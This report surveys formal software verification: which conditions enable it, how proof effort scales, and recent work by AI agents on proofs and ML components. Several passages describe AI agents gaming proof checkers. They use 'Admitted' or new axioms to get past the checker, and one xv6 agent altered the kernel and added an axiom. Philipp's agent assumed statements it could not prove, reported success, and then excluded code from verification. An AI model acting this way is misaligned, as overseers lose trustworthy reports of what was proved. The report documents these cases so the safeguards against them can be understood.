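A condition isn't necessary if researchers verified something without it, and it isn't enough by itself if a system met it and still went unverified for decades.

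| Condition | Verified without it | Had it, but failed or waited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specification written in advance | seL4 | Standard ML | Helpful |
| A stable interface | TLS 1.3's record layer, while the standard was a draft | C, SQL | Helpful |
| Small size | Air traffic control software with 250,000 lines | VIPER | Helpful, and close to necessary for a kernel like seL4 |
| Modular structure | seL4's tightly connected core | PSOS, with its 17 layers | Helpful, especially for large systems |
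| A formal meaning for the layer below | No known case | Much software written in C | Necessary |
| Mature tools | No realistic case | SQL databases | Necessary |
| Freedom to redesign for proof | xv6, OpenSSL's SHA-256 | PSOS, VIPER | Helpful |
| A buyer for whom bugs are costly | CakeML | Web browsers | Needed for most production use, but not for a first proof |

Verification is feasible only where someone can write a specification, because every proof needs one. The team can write it during the project, as seL4's did.

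A proof about a program also needs a definition of what each statement or instruction does. The VFiasco project got stuck trying to define C++ this way. COBOL, still common in banks and government, has the same problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that every vendor added its own extensions, so each version needs its own definition. Researchers who tried in the 1990s said their work applied to 40% of COBOL.

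A team can write the missing definition itself, as CompCert's developers did for C and PowerPC assembly, and later teams can reuse it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof about a small open-source Microsoft processor. The team started from Microsoft's existing Sail definition of the instruction set and built a prototype compiler that translates Sail definitions into a form that commercial hardware tools accept. Other RISC-V designers can now use their own Sail definitions in the same way.

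Judging when tools are "mature" is harder, because successful teams such as seL4's built many of their own. Timing still mattered, though, since HACL*'s proof of Curve25519 came only three years after Langley gave up on his own attempt.

The case for redesign is weaker than many people in the field expected. In *Certified Software* (2010), Zhong Shao warned that verifying software after the fact would be extremely expensive or simply impossible if its developers had not had the proof in mind. Expensive is right. In the early 1990s, engineers analysed the finished software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. They started with procedures that call no others and worked upward, comparing each with its specification. The team grew from 15 people to 95 and took four and a half years. (Its tools did not produce proofs for a small checker, so this would not count as a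 first proof here.)

Still, the proof in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) covers the ordinary version of the xv6 kernel, apart from bug fixes and a few other minor changes. It has about 240 lines of proof per line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4, although AI agents wrote much of it and had little reason to keep it short.

A rough estimate of how much effort redesign saves comes from Cogent, a programming language without loops or recursion whose compiler proves that its C output is correct. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that they wrote two file systems in Cogent and verified two important operations of one of them. They estimate that the language reduced the verification effort by a third to a half. That saving is useful, but too small to make an infeasible verification project feasible.

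Research grants paid for most of the first proofs in the table, so buyers matter more after the first proof than before it. Estimates of the cost to buyers vary. In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Gernot Heiser put verified code at two to three times the cost of ordinary low-assurance code. Klein and colleagues put it at about five times the cost of good conventional engineering for embedded systems. Either figure is easy to justify for reactor software but hard to justify for most other software.

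### How proof effort grows with size

The most detailed measurements come from the seL4 team, who had years of recorded changes to study. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) compared nine projects related to the kernel and found that effort in person-weeks grows linearly with lines of proof.

The length of the specification, in turn, closely follows the length of the code. In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues measured both for each function that seL4 offers to programs, and found correlations above 0.9 between specification and C code. "Function points", an industry measure of how much a program does for its users, hardly predicted the amount of code. Managers who want an estimate of code size may therefore have to pay for a formal specification first.

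Proofs grow faster than the statements they prove. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof. They measured the size s of each lemma's statement by counting the different definitions in it. The length P of the proof then follows a quadratic curve. For large statements this means roughly:

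P ≈ a × s²

Proof length grows roughly with the square of the number of definitions in a statement, so a statement with twice as many definitions needs about four times as much proof. The scaling constant differs widely from project to project. Within a project, this curve explains between 69% and 94% of the variation in proof length, but in most cases only after the team had excluded definitions that the proof never used. An engineer forecasting the length of a proof would have to guess which definitions to exclude.

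Invariants probably explain part of this, since doubling both the operations and the invariants in a system quadruples the number of combinations to prove.

Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of code size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* turns this into a formula, using seL4's roughly 10,000 lines and 20 person-years as the reference. For a program with n lines:

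effort ≈ 20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

The formula gives about 4,900 person-years for the database engine SQLite, which has 156,000 lines of code, and 320 million person-years for Linux, which has about 40 million lines.

These numbers deserve little trust. The quadratic relation holds between lemmas in the same project, but nobody has shown that it holds between whole systems. Klein and colleagues say they have not yet connected the number of definitions in a lemma to the length of a specification.

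The formula is also inaccurate for systems that people have verified. It predicts 245 person-years for 35,000 lines of flight-control code in the Eurofighter Typhoon, but the survey of deployed systems by Huang and colleagues lists 1.5. For iFACTS, a British air traffic control system with 250,000 lines, it predicts 12,500 person-years, and the survey lists more than 50. Both projects had advantages that seL4 lacked. Tools generated the Eurofighter code from engineering diagrams, which makes the proofs easier to automate, and the iFACTS programmers used SPARK, a language designed for verification.

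Program structure may also explain some of the difference. If engineers can split a program of n lines into m equal parts and verify each one separately, the total effort is proportional to m × (n/m)² = n²/m, so it falls by a factor of m. By the formula, ten independent parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years, whereas a single program of 100,000 lines that can't be split would take 2,000. seL4 may be an unusually bad guide to the effort other software would need, because the parts of a microkernel depend on each other so heavily.

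### Linux, SQL databases and web browsers

Linux, SQL databases and web browsers have been around for decades, and their bugs affect billions of people. As of December 2026, no known proof of correctness covers the whole of Linux, or the whole of any mainstream SQL database or web browser.

Linux does well on several of the conditions. Its developers try hard not to break programs that already run on it, and C has a usable formal meaning. The obvious problem is its size. Even if effort grew only in proportion to code, verifying Linux at seL4's rate would take 80,000 person-years, while a 2008 estimate put the effort of developing the whole kernel at 7,500. Verifying device drivers also requires a formal description of each device, which usually doesn't exist.

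Researchers have instead verified pieces of Linux, such as WireGuard's Curve25519 code, or additions to it. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for BPF, the system that lets users load small programs into the running kernel. Each program would come with a proof, which the kernel would check before running the program.

Databases are a better test of whether demand matters, because they meet most of the other conditions. SQL has been a standard since 1986, and the relational theory behind it was mathematical from the start. Databases can also be small; SQLite is smaller than iFACTS. In 2010, researchers published a verified relational database built with Ynot, a Coq library. Huang and colleagues report that it had about 3,000 lines and took eight person-years. Sixteen years later, the databases that most companies use are still unverified.

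Part of the explanation is probably that no single company has a reason to pay for verification. If one company verified an open-source database, all its competitors would also benefit. Each product also has its own dialect of SQL, so a verified replacement would have to copy the quirks that existing programs rely on. *GenDB-V* (2026) describes AI agents that write new database engines, some much faster than established ones, together with proofs. This removes much of the cost of the proof, but users would still have to move to a new engine.

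Browsers fail more of the tests. Chrome has about 50 million lines, and the web standards it implements change constantly. Firefox and Chrome both contain verified cryptography, though, and *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified just-in-time compiler, the kind of component that browsers use to run JavaScript quickly. The research browser Quark has a small verified kernel that controls what the much larger unverified remainder can do. Its developers needed only ten person-months because they proved some security properties and did not try to prove that web pages appear correctly, which is hard to define.

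### Does most software have a specification?

In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois argues that the lack of specifications is the main limit on formal verification. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it produces a verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. That would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it, because CompCert exists. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser, nobody would know what to prove.

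Dodds says useful specifications have five features. They use fairly simple mathematics, make the system easier to reason about, and describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree that the system should match them, and they don't change much when the system does. Specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have all five features, but Dodds thinks such systems are a tiny and unrepresentative niche. For a browser, a word processor or even the PDF format, Dodds says there is reason to believe that "no precise and coherent specification can be written".

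The usual problem, in this view, is too many informal specifications. A system may have manuals, slide decks, test suites and descriptions of what users want, all of which can conflict. With old software, the program itself may be the specification, because other people's programs depend on its current behavior. Proving that such a program meets its specification would show only that it does what it already does.

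The evidence from deployed systems mostly supports Dodds. Huang and colleagues found that the easiest programs to verify seem to be those with complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs. Ciphers and compilers fit that description well. Apart from research prototypes, they found no application with a verified graphical interface. SQL databases don't fit the argument as neatly, because their core is about as easy to specify as a compiler, yet no one has verified the main ones.

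The best reply is that a proof doesn't need a complete specification. Shao accepted in *Certified Software* that a full description of correct behaviour may be too long for anyone to understand, but said that many safety and security properties of whole systems can be stated briefly. Dodds gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks that ordinary "safe" programs have no memory errors, whatever else they do.

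This works even for browsers. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) considers a browser that downloads machine code from a website it doesn't trust. Before running the code, the browser passes it to a checker, which should accept only code that cannot touch memory outside its own area. The team verified the checker without specifying anything about web pages. They assumed that the software that the downloaded code uses to draw on the screen or access the network is correct.

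So the disagreement is about how much of the harm comes from failures that someone can describe briefly. The share is large for security, where *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of vulnerabilities to memory errors, which are easy to specify. The share is much smaller when the software does the wrong thing without crashing or leaking.

A property proved for part of a system can also fail to hold for the whole. CoCon, a system for managing academic conferences, has a proof that its core keeps papers and reviews confidential. During the second conference it managed, a bug in the unverified web interface still made privacy violations possible.

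### What the survey of deployed systems found

The survey by Huang and colleagues, which *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted in October 2025, is the broadest look at verified software in use. To qualify, a system needed a mathematical proof of some of its required properties, and either public availability on the Web or strong evidence that several users relied on it in production. The team searched the literature and sent out a questionnaire, receiving replies about 20 systems. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates, of which 32 met the criteria. They confirmed that 21 of those were still active, and they describe 11 in detail.

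Of the 32 systems, 19 are compilers, libraries or operating systems. Another seven control aircraft, trains, a road tunnel or a nuclear plant, or help manage air traffic. This fits the idea that software gets verified only when its specification is unusually clean or its buyer is unusually worried about failure.

In 22 of the surveyed projects, the team had to rely on something unverified, and 14 teams reported performance problems, either in the finished program or in the verification itself. Seven said that an average developer would find their methods difficult. The survey names the need for experts as the key obstacle in one place and cost in another, though these may be much the same obstacle. But training engineers wasn't always slow. The engineers on SHOLIS, a naval system that took 19 person-years to verify, needed only a five-day course in its specification language and a ten-day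 course in SPARK.

Verifying a new version usually took much less work than the first proof. For seL4, adding one large feature took less than 10% of the original effort. For iFACTS, the first full run took three hours, but small changes could be rechecked in seconds. Even so, many of the projects the team first considered had ended soon after completion because they were only research. Users rejected some verified systems, such as the mobile operating system ExpressOS, mainly because the systems didn't work with users' existing software.

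### The problem with studying successes

Huang and colleagues surveyed deployed verified software, so their criteria would exclude projects that never produced any, such as PSOS, UCLA Secure Unix and VFiasco. They acknowledge that published papers usually report successes. They also found little information about whether teams had verified later updates, and they note that their sample contains no machine learning software.

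The table of lags has the same bias, because most of its rows are there only because a proof exists. The median first-proof lag in the table is 12.5 years. Adding SQL, Linux and web browsers, which all have longer waits, raises it only to 14. But it would take just nine unverified interfaces, each more than 24 years old, to make "not yet verified" the typical result, and it isn't hard to think of nine. The average lag therefore depends almost entirely on which unverified interfaces one counts.

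The verdicts on the eight conditions have a related weakness, because the table includes only failures that people wrote about, and projects that fail early rarely publish. Dozens of unknown teams might have failed for lack of a condition that looks merely helpful in the table.

Another problem with stability as an explanation is that verification can cause it. Developers have a reason to leave an interface alone once a proof depends on it. Klein and colleagues report that, during the original seL4 proof, the team had to rework 17% of the proof after changing less than 5% of the code. Verification also avoids some later changes by helping researchers find flaws early, as they did in TLS 1.3 while it was still a draft.

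Floating-point arithmetic and SHA-256 both had fixed definitions at least ten years before the first proof. For seL4 and TLS 1.3, the interface and the proof work developed together, and the proof work may have helped to settle the interface. Those two cases are therefore poor evidence that a team should wait for an interface to settle before trying to verify it.

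## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

People wrote every first proof in the table of lags except the one for xv6, which was written mostly by AI agents, language models that edit files and run programs on their own. Agents should make future delays much shorter if most of the past delays came from the labour of writing proofs, but they will help less if the main cause was the difficulty of deciding what to prove.

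### How an agent works with a proof checker

People first state the theorem they want proved. An agent then breaks it into smaller statements, called lemmas, and writes a proof of each. The proof checker either accepts the attempt or reports which step failed and what remained to prove, in which case the agent tries again.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested a simple version of this loop. The program gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the name of one lemma and up to 30 attempts to prove it, with no advice about strategy. Most of the lemmas came from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that share memory, where a single lemma can take an expert days to prove. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules. Earlier systems, which prescribed how the model should build a proof, had success rates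 between 12% and 48% on their own tests, most of which were easier.

The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because people's proofs of these lemmas have been public for years and the model may have seen them in training. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from Iris to its unfinished Lean version, but their Rocq originals were public too. People had also already chosen and stated every lemma, which is a large part of the work in a new project.

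The loop also needs rules against cheating. Rocq users can write "Admitted" in place of a proof, like Isabelle's "sorry", and an agent can use it to get past the checker. Kan and colleagues therefore block any edit that adds "Admitted" or a new axiom, and check that the agent has not dropped or altered the lemma.

### A kernel that nobody designed for proof

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) used Claude Code to verify the teaching kernel xv6. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions, and the proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days, including building a new framework on top of Iris for reasoning about the hardware.

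The main theorem is about what a user sees on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A bug almost anywhere in the kernel could make it print something else, so the proof has to cover eight processor cores (seL4's proofs cover only one), interrupts, disk transfers and power cuts. The theorem also covers several other commands, and files that must survive a reboot.

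The proved property is a safety property, which means it limits what the system may print without requiring it to print anything. A kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it, so the team ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. They also have no proof that one program can't spy on another, while seL4 has had such a proof since 2012.

The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in its search program, grep. For example, when asked to kill process 0, the kernel marked an unused entry in its process table as killed, so the next program to receive that entry died as soon as it started.

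The agents were good at individual proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. They first described every file system function by its effect on the bytes on the disk, and the specifications grew too complicated to finish. They made progress again only after the authors made them reason about files and directories instead. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. Once, an agent changed the kernel and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised.

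The team's instructions to the agents were about three times as long as its paper. Kaashoek, a member of the team, also co-wrote xv6, so we can't tell from this case how a less expert team would do.

### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, found a way to avoid writing specifications by starting from fuzz tests, short programs that many open-source projects already maintain. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that compiles a test and its library into one program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes. The system then automatically generates a theorem that the program ends normally for every input under 64 MB, whatever the modelled operating system does. Claude writes the proof in Rocq.

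If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. An agent could abuse this by deleting code that is hard to verify, so the system penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for people to audit.

According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs for all 239 tests total about 180 million lines. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also proved the much stronger claim that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code matches the published standard.

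Working on machine code avoided the problem that had stopped VFiasco. Several of these libraries are in C++, but a proof about the compiled program only needs definitions of the processor and the operating system. However, the proof covers only that compiled program, so it doesn't apply to the x86 and Arm versions that most people use.

A larger drawback is that a fuzz test uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up library that reads data in pieces. When a program requests more bytes than remain, the library should return only what is left, but its code compares the request with the total size of the data. With 64 bytes of data, a first request for 40 works. A second request for 40 should return the remaining 24, but the library copies 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The library's fuzz test reads only once, so a proof that the test never crashes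 is correct even though the library has this bug.

Across the 29 real libraries examined, the fuzz tests called an average of 22% of the functions available to users. This understates the coverage somewhat, because those functions call others. But for the JSON library cJSON, the figure was only 6.5%.

Lim and colleagues wrote replacement tests that make any permitted sequence of calls, and these reach 89% of the functions on average. Nobody has yet proved that the libraries pass them. A proof needs an invariant that holds after every possible sequence of calls. A simple example is "the reading position is never past the end of the data", but the invariants for real libraries are much more complicated. Anthropic's results therefore don't show that agents could verify the same libraries for every use.

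### From Signal's protocol to its machine code

Google DeepMind chose a target for which freedom from crashes would not be enough, the encryption in the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took the company's agents four weeks. Their 6.5 million lines of Lean rest on the 26,000 lines that people have to trust. (The company's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines", perhaps because it counts differently.)

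The proofs cover how two people set up a conversation and exchange messages. Under stated assumptions about the ciphers, an attacker with an ordinary computer can neither read nor forge the messages. Stealing a user's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages, and the conversation can become secure again after a theft. The guarantee against a future quantum computer is weaker because it covers only the secrecy of the initial handshake, and its proof treats ciphers as unbreakable, as ProVerif does.

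The team put two old bugs back into the code to test whether the theorems would rule them out. In both cases, they got a machine-checked proof that the buggy code violated one of the security theorems. This test is a good safeguard against specifications that almost any program would satisfy.

Project Everest never finished its proof of the TLS 1.3 handshake. Signal's protocol is different, so the comparison is loose, but connecting that protocol's security theorems to compiled code in four weeks suggests that agents can help with more than routine lemmas.

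DeepMind verified a small command-line tool linked to Signal's library, not the Signal app. The proofs also leave out key generation. If that code produced predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even if the rest of the code were correct. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

### Two projects with a human comparison

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. The pass names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x), then compute f(y)". An earlier attempt to verify it by hand had stalled, and experts had spent several months verifying a related pass. Using the related pass's proof as a template, Claude Code verified the new pass in about 96 hours, while Paraskevopoulou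 gave guidance and reviewed the results but wrote no proofs.

The finished proof covers only programs that eventually stop. The agent found a counterexample proving that the experts' method for programs that run forever doesn't work for this pass. That is useful mathematics, but the experiment mostly tested whether an agent can adapt a known method.

The second project covered far more code but proved less about most of it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents at the German company secunet wrote and verified about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, ranging from ciphers to a messaging client. SPARK's verifier generated 49,280 statements to prove, and the agents and solvers proved them all. For hash functions, AES and the X25519 key exchange, the proofs show that the code computes the right answer. For ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the network protocols, they show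 only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows.

Defects remained after all of this. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code for encoding messages was correct only for the smallest. That size passed its official tests, so only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

In the code for SSH, which secures remote logins, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. It computed

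hash(K, X, H, session)

when the standard requires

hash(K, H, X, session)

When Philipp tested the code against OpenSSH, the most common implementation of SSH, the connection appeared to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed. No proof could have caught the error, because nobody had specified the order of the fields.

The agent also cheated by telling the verifier to assume some statements about ML-KEM that it couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. A complete ban on exclusions wasn't practical because SPARK can't verify some code, such as the network code.

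### How much effort did agents save?

| Task | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small kernel | seL4: 20 person-years, 23 lines of proof per line of C | xv6: about one person-year at most, 240 lines of proof per line of code |
| One pass of CertiCoq | Several months, 5,300 lines of proof | About four days, 7,800 lines of proof |
| FrodoKEM without run-time errors | Six weeks for a junior developer | About six hours of supervision |

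The xv6 figure assumes that its two authors did all the human work and worked on every one of the 102 days.

All three comparisons suggest that agents cut human effort by a factor of roughly 20 or more, but each has weaknesses. The xv6 team could build on Iris and an official definition of RISC-V, whereas nearly half the effort on seL4's proof went into tools and libraries. CertiCoq's agent had a template, and Philipp calls the FrodoKEM comparison illustrative only. The true factor could easily be several times smaller. Even so, the quadratic formula based on seL4 predicts nearly nine person-years for a kernel of xv6's size, so it no longer describes what an expert team can do.

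Proof-to-code ratios have lost most of their value as a measure of effort, since a longer proof now mainly takes more computing time. Some of the length in the xv6 project was deliberate. The team had agents spell out individual steps that a human would have left to an automatic search, because the checker processes spelled-out steps faster.

### What stayed expensive

Deciding what to prove is still hard, and agents can make mistakes in the theorem statements that are easy to miss. Near the end of the xv6 project, the authors asked an agent to confirm that every part was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was still empty, because the theorem assumed that each reboot started with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this earlier in a long design document that the authors had not read in full. Rocq had accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as stated.

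Human review also limits how large a specification can usefully be. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two of the most important libraries on their list, because each has more than 2,000 functions. They judged that nobody could properly review a specification covering that many.

Models of hardware need checking too. While proving facts about xv6's memory, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the official RISC-V model let one core restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted. They also found that the tool that translates the model into Lean wrongly evaluated B in "A and B" even when A was false. To test the rest of their model, they ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and proved that the model allows every result they saw. Their model still assumes that a core's writes to memory reach other cores in order, though RISC-V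 does not require this of every chip.

Many servers and PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary 64-bit x86 Linux program.

Agents can help with specifications as well as proofs. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports that agents wrote most of a proof about a multicore processor design that reorders instructions, which raises the kind of memory problem that chip makers had found hard. The agents noticed that the specification allowed behaviour it should have ruled out, and proposed the right correction. But when they rewrote some of the project's definitions, people compared about 500 lines with the originals by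 hand.

AI reduced the work of updating proofs much more for changes to code than for changes to specifications. Any edit to xv6 can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs everywhere. Agents repaired them all within several hours each time. Re-verifying seL4 after one change to less than 5% of its code had taken about a person-year. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich strengthened a specification, they often discovered its problems one at a time, and each round took about an hour. They describe this as the slowest part of the process.

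### When the checker is wrong

Nobody reads millions of lines of proof, so the guarantee depends on the checker. Shortly after Anthropic announced a genuine 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a very short, bogus one. The bug responsible affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next test release.

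Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but a bug like this could let someone "prove" that a faulty program is correct. The risk is greater with agents than with people, because an agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, and Philipp's agent took a shortcut when one was available.

One defence is to check the same result in two systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so both systems would have to accept a false result for it to go undetected. Another defence is to use a checker that has been proved correct, such as con-leche. The proof can rule out programming errors in the checker, but some other program has to check that proof. The consistency of the logic also remains an assumption, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

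### Kleppmann's prediction, one year later

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected proofs to become far cheaper just as people began to need them more, because AI writes code faster than anyone can review it. The hard part would then be writing the right specification, and the last obstacle would be cultural, since most engineers still think verification is impractical.

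The prediction about cost came true within a year. The one about specifications has held up too. Lim and colleagues say that the bottleneck is now what to prove, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach the same conclusion. (They work for a company that sells help with specifications, so they have an interest in saying so.)

There is much less evidence that verification has become mainstream. Experts in verification or security ran all five projects, and Zeldovich worked on both the xv6 proof and Anthropic's. Tolmach and Klaus describe something closer to everyday use. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to translate one of the company's software libraries into Lean, and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. This is a productive way to find bugs, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that it doesn't show whether the code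 is correct. Verification may well become a common way to find bugs before people routinely use it to guarantee that code is correct.

### Is "verified" still a useful word?

Critics worry that as proofs become easier to produce, the word "verified" will become misleading. According to Smith's headline, Claude's proofs "verify 123 open source libraries", but the theorems are about 239 particular programs that use those libraries. Lim and colleagues warn that such a label can create a false sense of security. A buyer might reasonably expect a "verified" library to work correctly, but most of secunet's collection isn't proven to do so either, because the proofs rule out only run-time errors.

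VIPER's marketing caused the same problem in the 1980s, when every proof took experts months or years. AI agents can now produce hundreds of narrow proofs in the time that one broad proof used to take, so there will be many more "verified" labels for people to misread. Kaashoek and Zeldovich set a better example by stating exactly which theorem they proved and rejecting the vague claim that "xv6 is correct or bug-free".

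The critics dispute the labels more than the value of the proofs. A no-crash theorem covers every input under 64 MB, which no amount of fuzzing can do, and trying to prove such theorems exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

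## Which parts of a machine learning system are ordinary software that can be verified?

A trained network is a fixed formula with a large set of learned numbers, its weights. Ordinary software and hardware feed data to the network, compute the formula and protect the weights, so the methods that worked for compilers and processors could in principle work here too. Most of these layers are easy to specify, at least roughly, but many of their interfaces are still changing:

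| Layer | A possible specification | Has the interface settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Every file decodes to what its format prescribes, and no file can crash the loader | Mostly; JPEG and PNG date from the 1990s |
| Automatic differentiation | The result is the derivative of the model's error with respect to each weight | Yes, as mathematics |
| Tensor compiler | The optimised program computes the same function as the original | Partly; developers keep adding operations |
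| GPU kernels | Each kernel computes a given formula, such as a matrix product | The formulas have, but the hardware features have not |
| Inference server | Every request gets an answer, and no user can learn about another's requests | No |
| Accelerator | The chip carries out its instructions correctly | No; new generations bring new instructions and number formats |
| Weight storage | Only approved programs can read the weights | Mostly; it relies on standard ciphers and access control |

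### Data loading and automatic differentiation

A data loader turns files such as images and documents into arrays of numbers. The closest thing to a verified loader is probably the set of open-source libraries that Anthropic published proofs for in October 2026, since several of them read common file formats. Most of those proofs only rule out crashes, and a loader can fail in other ways, such as repeating some training examples and skipping others.

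To improve a model, the training software must compute how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Automatic differentiation does this by applying the chain rule to every step of the program that computes the error.

The definition of a derivative is centuries old, but the result of automatic differentiation doesn't always match it. Suppose a program returns 0 if x = 0 and returns x otherwise. It computes f(x) = x, whose derivative is 1 everywhere. Automatic differentiation uses only the branch the program takes, so at x = 0 it differentiates the constant 0 and gets 0. A correctness theorem has to exclude such points or handle them separately.

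In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used Lean to verify Certigrad, a small machine learning system. They proved that the derivatives it estimates from random samples are right on average. The proof was about exact real numbers, but the program used floating-point arithmetic.

### The tensor compiler

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, so a list and a grid are both tensors. Developers describe a model as a series of operations on tensors, and a tensor compiler such as XLA replaces groups of operations with faster equivalents.

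Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, studied the 175 replacement rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier. Their tool proved 115 of them correct for tensors of any size and number of dimensions, nearly all in under a second each. Previously, people had to write proofs this general by hand in a proof assistant.

Checking a rule only on lists is not enough. In one of the team's examples, the original program keeps the first half of a tensor along each dimension, and the replacement keeps every second element, starting with the first. Both then set an element to 0 if all its position numbers, counting from 0, are at least 1. Both programs turn the list (a, b, c, d) into (a, 0). In a 4 × 4 grid, however, the top row is row 0, so neither program sets its elements to 0. The original keeps the row's first two elements and the replacement keeps its first and third, so the rule is wrong.

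Because nobody can check every number of dimensions, the team proved that each rule has a limit on how many need checking. Any counterexample with more dimensions can be reduced to one within the limit. An SMT solver then checks the cases up to that limit. For 110 of the rules, there was only one case to check.

The tool can also improve the compiler. XLA's developers had restricted one rule about padding, which inserts extra values around or between a tensor's elements. They explained in a comment that the general case was hard and that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". Arora and colleagues found a general version and proved it correct.

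The team rewrote the rules in its own language, so XLA's C++ code could still contain mistakes. The language also can't express the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory. The proofs treat numbers as exact, which is a bigger problem one layer down.

### Why two correct kernels give different answers

A GPU kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel, is a small program that runs in thousands of threads at once on a graphics processor. To add up a long list of numbers, a kernel might give each thread a few of them and then combine the subtotals. A faster kernel often divides the work differently, which changes the order of the additions.

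With exact numbers the order makes no difference, but floating-point addition is not associative. The usual 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, but not the number between them. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different results:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first sum, each 1 disappears when the processor rounds. Every addition obeys IEEE 754, so neither kernel has a bug. The standard specifies exactly one right answer for each division on AMD's K5, but it doesn't specify the order in which to add three or more numbers, and a large matrix product adds thousands. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) say in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that optimised kernels almost never match the original bit for bit.

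So "the result equals the mathematical function" is unusable as a specification, because correct kernels would fail it. One alternative is to prove an error bound. If a kernel adds n numbers in any order, rounding to nearest and without overflow, then:

error ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error from a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. For the sum above, the bound is just over 2, and the worse of the two answers is off by exactly 2.

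The bound is much less useful when large numbers cancel. For example, the exact value of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1, but the bound allows an error of almost 24, so a kernel that returned 20 would meet the specification. Ordinary tests have a similar problem because they must tolerate small differences. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a kernel could wrongly skip a step that limits large values and still pass some tests, even though the model becomes less accurate.

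The other approach is to fix the order of operations, so that all correct kernels produce identical bits. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) does this. Fixing the order makes correctness easy to define, but it rules out many of the reorderings that make kernels fast.

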